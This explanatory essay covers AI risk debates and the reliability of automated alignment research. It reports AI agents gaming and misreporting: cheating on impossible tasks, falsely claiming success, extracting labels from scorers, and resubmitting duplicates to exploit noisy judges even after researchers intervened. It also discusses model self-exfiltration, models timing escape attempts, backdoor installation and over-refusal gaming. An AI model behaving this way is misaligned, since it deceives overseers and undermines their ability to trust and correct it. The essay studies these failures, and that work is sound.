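The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society should prepare for AI mainly by becoming more resilient, meaning better able to absorb failures and recover from them. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because each stage of road testing had to be safe enough before the next could begin.

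Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that tests before release will be reliable. One of their examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The favorable test result was a false positive about a safety-critical product, and use in hospitals exposed it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve society's ability to catch and limit such failures than rely entirely on preventing them. They also warn that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology.

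In the 2026 incidents, people contained the agents and learned from the failures, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. But they think risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and most of these incidents happened during training or testing. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't protect against a model that acts before anyone outside the company has adopted it, and it doesn't slow a developer's own use of a model such as Model 2.

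Benton expects that within a couple of years people may share the world with AI agents that are smarter than any human, have different aims from their overseers, and have abilities nobody can effectively constrain. He thinks humanity may not survive this. Cotra is very unsure whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly become able to topple states, so she finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

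Both sides can accept trial and error with a model that people can catch and shut down, even if it is better than any expert at many kinds of work. They disagree about systems capable enough to prevent their own correction by hiding from monitors, running beyond the developer's reach or outmanoeuvring the institutions that would respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of systems far more advanced than today's, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Benton thinks systems that can prevent their own correction could arrive soon. If one did, there would be no upper limit on the time needed to withdraw it or on L.

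Anthropic's safety case also treats irreversible threats separately. The main ones are that a model copies itself out of the company or keeps running inside it without permission. Anthropic thinks it would probably detect and mitigate both before they caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz is unconvinced, particularly about a model that had already escaped. He also expects a sufficiently capable model to wait until an attempt is likely to succeed, because a failed one would reveal its aims. If he is right, people could reverse a long series of failures and still have little warning of the first irreversible one.

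## Whether automated research widens the gap

Developers have begun to use AI agents to propose alignment methods, run experiments and report the results. Agents may produce more false positives than people, and their errors may be harder to spot. Both problems would also affect capabilities research, so they widen the gap only if they do more harm in alignment research.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

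*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives five reasons why errors in an agent's research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. Most of these reasons matter less in capabilities research.

Automated research may widen the gap through optimisation pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so agents learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, and the mistakes that remain are mostly those people miss. This can happen wherever people judge the work, but capabilities researchers depend less on such judgement because they can check a claim that a model is faster by measuring its speed, however persuasive the report is.

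Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so details no reviewer would check might reveal that something is a test. Agents presumably make equally strange mistakes in capabilities research, but recognising a test seldom helps a model write better code.

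Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, in capabilities research as well as alignment research. In capabilities research, the finished model provides a check that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement, but a safety assessment often has no such check.

High volumes of research cause problems in both fields, since hurried reviewers miss more errors. But a capabilities team can ignore most of what its agents produce, take the best method and try it on a larger model. A safety assessment may draw on hundreds of results, and someone has to work out how they depend on each other.

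Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow. Agents might also invent training methods nobody understands, but a developer can use such a method if it clearly improves the model. When safety can't be tested directly, the argument may be most of the evidence that a model is safe. Much of the difference between alignment and capabilities research disappears where researchers can test for a kind of misalignment directly and safely.

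### Whether copies of a model can correct one another

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote that paper, raised the problem of correlated errors in a comment on Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. Pfau argued that people can trust science because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. A field staffed by copies of one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose that protection.

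Pfau added that reviewers can't easily isolate the judgements that need checking. An agent writing a codebase makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and double-checking them all is impractical. Pfau also expects bad judgements to become more common as models take on work that lacks good human examples.

Leike agreed that correlated errors are worth worrying about. He expects a period in which agents do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, so people could notice shared errors and adjust the agents' instructions. He thinks most of the small decisions don't matter much. He pointed out that an agent only as good as a human researcher doesn't have to go far beyond human examples, which developers can collect from alignment researchers.

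Pfau replied that agents may become good at research in ways people can't follow. After producing many papers' worth of results in a week, an agent might, like an experienced scientist, sense which ideas are promising without being able to say why. People would then have to let the agent choose the direction of research or give up much of its speed.

Leike's remedy should work for errors that people notice, but it offers little against errors that both the agents and their reviewers miss. Its value therefore depends largely on how often they miss the same errors. Nobody has measured this for alignment research in general, though experiments have begun to show how similarly agents behave.

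### Claims of success on impossible tasks

Impossible tasks are a useful test of a research agent because the only correct report is that the agent failed. Bowkis and colleagues cite two April 2026 results on impossible coding tasks from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. In the same month, Anthropic reported a cheating rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, which fell to 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating.

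Newer models have done much better on related tests. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives Claude Fable 5 a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

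These tests measure different things, so the rates don't form a single trend. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

False claims of success matter a lot in research because most ideas fail. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, the tests reject 855 of the 900 bad ideas and miss 20 of the 100 good ones. If an agent reported success anyway for 29% of the 875 ideas that failed the tests, there would be 293 false positives and 86 true ones, so 77% of the positive results would be wrong instead of 36%. If it did so for 5% of them, 52% would be wrong. The 29% is probably too high for ordinary research, since agents tend to cheat and overclaim more on harder tasks. The arithmetic is the same for alignment and capabilities research, but a developer can often expose a false claim that code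 works by running it.

### Agents against people at weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compared agents with people on a problem that resembles supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisors. A small "teacher" model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a larger "student" model learns from the labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

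share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Their best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent had its own starting direction, could read the others' findings on a forum, and could submit predictions for scoring without limit.

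The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. They could also extract correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

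None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks.

The best method partly carried over to other tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second method the researchers tried recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. They also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by only 0.5 points, within the noise.

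The two accounts of that trial differ. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top ideas and give its original score as 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have had a production trial. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's judgements properly, and they tried only a simple way of doing so. It would have been wrong to assume from the small-model score that the method was ready for production, but the trial showed this without putting anyone at risk.

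### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection (where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find training methods for a small model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Wen and Kirchner had also worked on the April study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

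The agents tried to raise scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They report that the best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking.

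The researchers then checked the methods in three other ways. On benchmarks the agents had never seen, the top method did better than the untrained model for all ten problems. In automated audits with new scenarios, the chosen methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every case. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of so many biases the agents' result upwards, and they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

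Their monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating, and the team excluded them. In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the team reported involved cheating. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor could detect, and the monitor was itself built from Claude models.

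The study also checked general ability, rejecting a method only if its scores fell by a statistically significant amount. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check, which could miss a loss of about 11 points. Chen and colleagues therefore say that passing the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

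### Agents that kept resubmitting the same work

Arcadia Impact's alignment team examined three automated research runs in 2026. In each, several Claude agents submitted findings to a shared leaderboard, typically a couple of hundred over about 16 hours. The team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve, so the questions wouldn't disturb the original. A second model then judged how well the agent's goal matched the researcher's.

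The first task was to teach a model new combinations of concepts without making it incoherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. When the team asked questions, it found that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor, and another was ignoring the public test and optimising for the hidden one. A third had concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise, so it submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit it.

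In the second run, agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, that would survive further training. The scoring was too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost immediately. They then invented harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The team considered this by far the most successful run, and saw roughly the same behaviour when they repeated it.

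For the third run, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and an AI judge scored the result. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, and all of them eventually resubmitted the same text until it received a higher score. They mostly kept doing this when the researchers intervened. A rerun with a different Claude model had similar results, and its agents settled on the same main evidence, the share of a testing tool's code that Claude had written.

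Three case studies are too few to establish how often agents behave like this, and asking the agents to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged it. But the reruns support Pfau's concern, since repeating a run, even with a different model from the same company, did little to diversify the research. The behaviour also occurs outside alignment research. A programmer who asked Claude to approximate images with polygons reported that its last 13 submissions differed only in their random seeds, although the instructions were to aim for good results on unseen images.

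### The best of 150 useless methods

Resubmitting the same work pays because scores are noisy and leaderboards keep the highest one. Honest agents can produce the same error by trying many different methods. Suppose 150 methods have no effect at all, and their scores differ only through independent noise that follows a normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the chance that one score is below x standard deviations, the chance that all of them are is Φ(x)¹⁵⁰. Setting this to one half gives the typical best score:

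Φ(x)¹⁵⁰ = 0.5, so Φ(x) ≈ 0.9954 and x ≈ 2.6

The highest-scoring useless method therefore appears to beat doing nothing by about 2.6 standard deviations. A single useless method chosen in advance would score that high by chance only about once in 220 tests.

| Useless methods tried | Typical best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,601 | 3.3 |

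If a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question test, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 150 useless methods would then seem to improve the score by about 9 points. If a person tried four useless methods, the best would typically seem to improve it by less than half as much.

Noise of this size can't explain how the agents closed 82% of the gap for deception, but it could affect which method came first. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on two leaderboards and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, a method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the difference between the bottom and the middle was much larger. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether real progress had stopped above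 the middle or become too slow to detect.

When some methods do work, selection exaggerates the winner's lead. If both the real effects and the noise follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that is real is about

variance of real effects / (variance of real effects + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the lead will disappear in a new test.

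### What more testing can and cannot fix

A held-out test removes this bias because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another. On new questions, a useless winner's expected lead falls from 2.6 standard deviations to zero. But the researchers must choose the winner before they run the test. If they test three useless finalists and keep the best, it will typically appear 0.8 standard deviations better than it is. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they relied on the audits for a fresh test of the ones they chose.

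Agents in that study also had to describe each method in a short paper before training began, and the system froze the paper before anyone saw a result. This makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards, but one of 150 methods can still win by luck. The frozen papers help against luck mainly because they show how many methods the agents tried, which a reviewer needs to know to set the threshold for a positive result. To keep the chance of any false positive among 150 useless methods at about 5%, the reviewer would have to require a lead of 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a single method.

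Replication averages out noise, as it did with the small mathematics exams. If a leaderboard ranked methods by the average of all their runs, an agent would gain nothing on average by resubmitting the same method. Agents also make replication cheaper. In the study of ten failures, each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to operate, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Automation could therefore reduce the number of lucky results that people believe, if developers spent enough of the savings repeating experiments.

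None of these measures corrects a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. A method's observed gain has three parts:

observed gain = improvement in the property + improvement in the score alone + noise

Repeating the test reduces only the noise. Chen and colleagues had agents improve performance on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Testing on more questions from the first benchmark would probably have confirmed the misleading gain.

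In another experiment, agents improved one jailbreak benchmark at a time, and a separate check rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the most extreme case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Refusing nearly everything raises scores on such a test, and the gain is real and repeatable, but users would soon complain. If a method instead taught a model to hide misbehaviour from tests, the gain could be just as repeatable and users might never notice the problem.

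Using several benchmarks helps if they have different faults. But the held-out test for power seeking used other games from one of the benchmarks the agents had worked on, so it may share that benchmark's faults. Wen and colleagues found that some tricks for exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on their harder test questions. They recommend trying agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Customers' new tasks often provide such a test for capability claims, but there may be no similar test for claims about how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

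### How a lucky score redirects later agents

A false positive can waste more effort when agents share a leaderboard, because later agents build on whatever is at the top. Suppose the first 30 methods are all useless, and the best of them scores about 2.0 standard deviations by chance. If another agent then finds a method with a real effect of one standard deviation, that method has only a 16% chance of beating the leader in a single test. An agent that trusts the leaderboard will therefore usually build on the useless method.

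If agents then try 120 useless variations, the typical best score rises from 2.0 to 2.6. A graph of the best result so far can never go down, so it appears to show steady progress even when there has been none. Retesting the top-scoring method before anyone builds on it would expose most of these errors, because a useless method has only about a 2% chance of scoring above 2.0 again.

Agents tend to converge on a few methods. In the jailbreak runs, Chen and colleagues started five agents with different human ideas and measured how many of eight types of method they explored. The variety was initially equivalent to nearly four equally common types, but it fell to little more than one by the second half of the run. People converge too. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method had the same central mechanism.

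Sharing findings also helps. Without the forum, the agents' best score for sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although Chen and colleagues caution that repeated runs can differ by more than this. In the weak-to-strong study, giving agents different starting directions kept them from converging so quickly and improved their results. Developers could keep the forum and still require agents to retest leading results or pursue separate lines of work.

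A faulty measure would be harder to recover from than a method that scored well by luck. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when agents design the measures as well as the methods, a flaw in a measure will affect all the later research that tries to improve scores on it. Arcadia's second run shows that agents already design useful tests when the original one is too easy, so people will be tempted to let them design the measures.

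Automation may also change how quickly people act on errors. In the earlier example, suppose agents make decisions and correct capability errors ten times as fast, but safety errors still take 24 months to correct. The chance of acting on a capability error stays at 20%, while the chance for a safety error rises from 86% to 98%. With the same costs as before, the safety error costs 6.1 times as much as the capability error, up from 5.2. If agents also correct safety errors ten times as fast, the ratio falls to 4.4.
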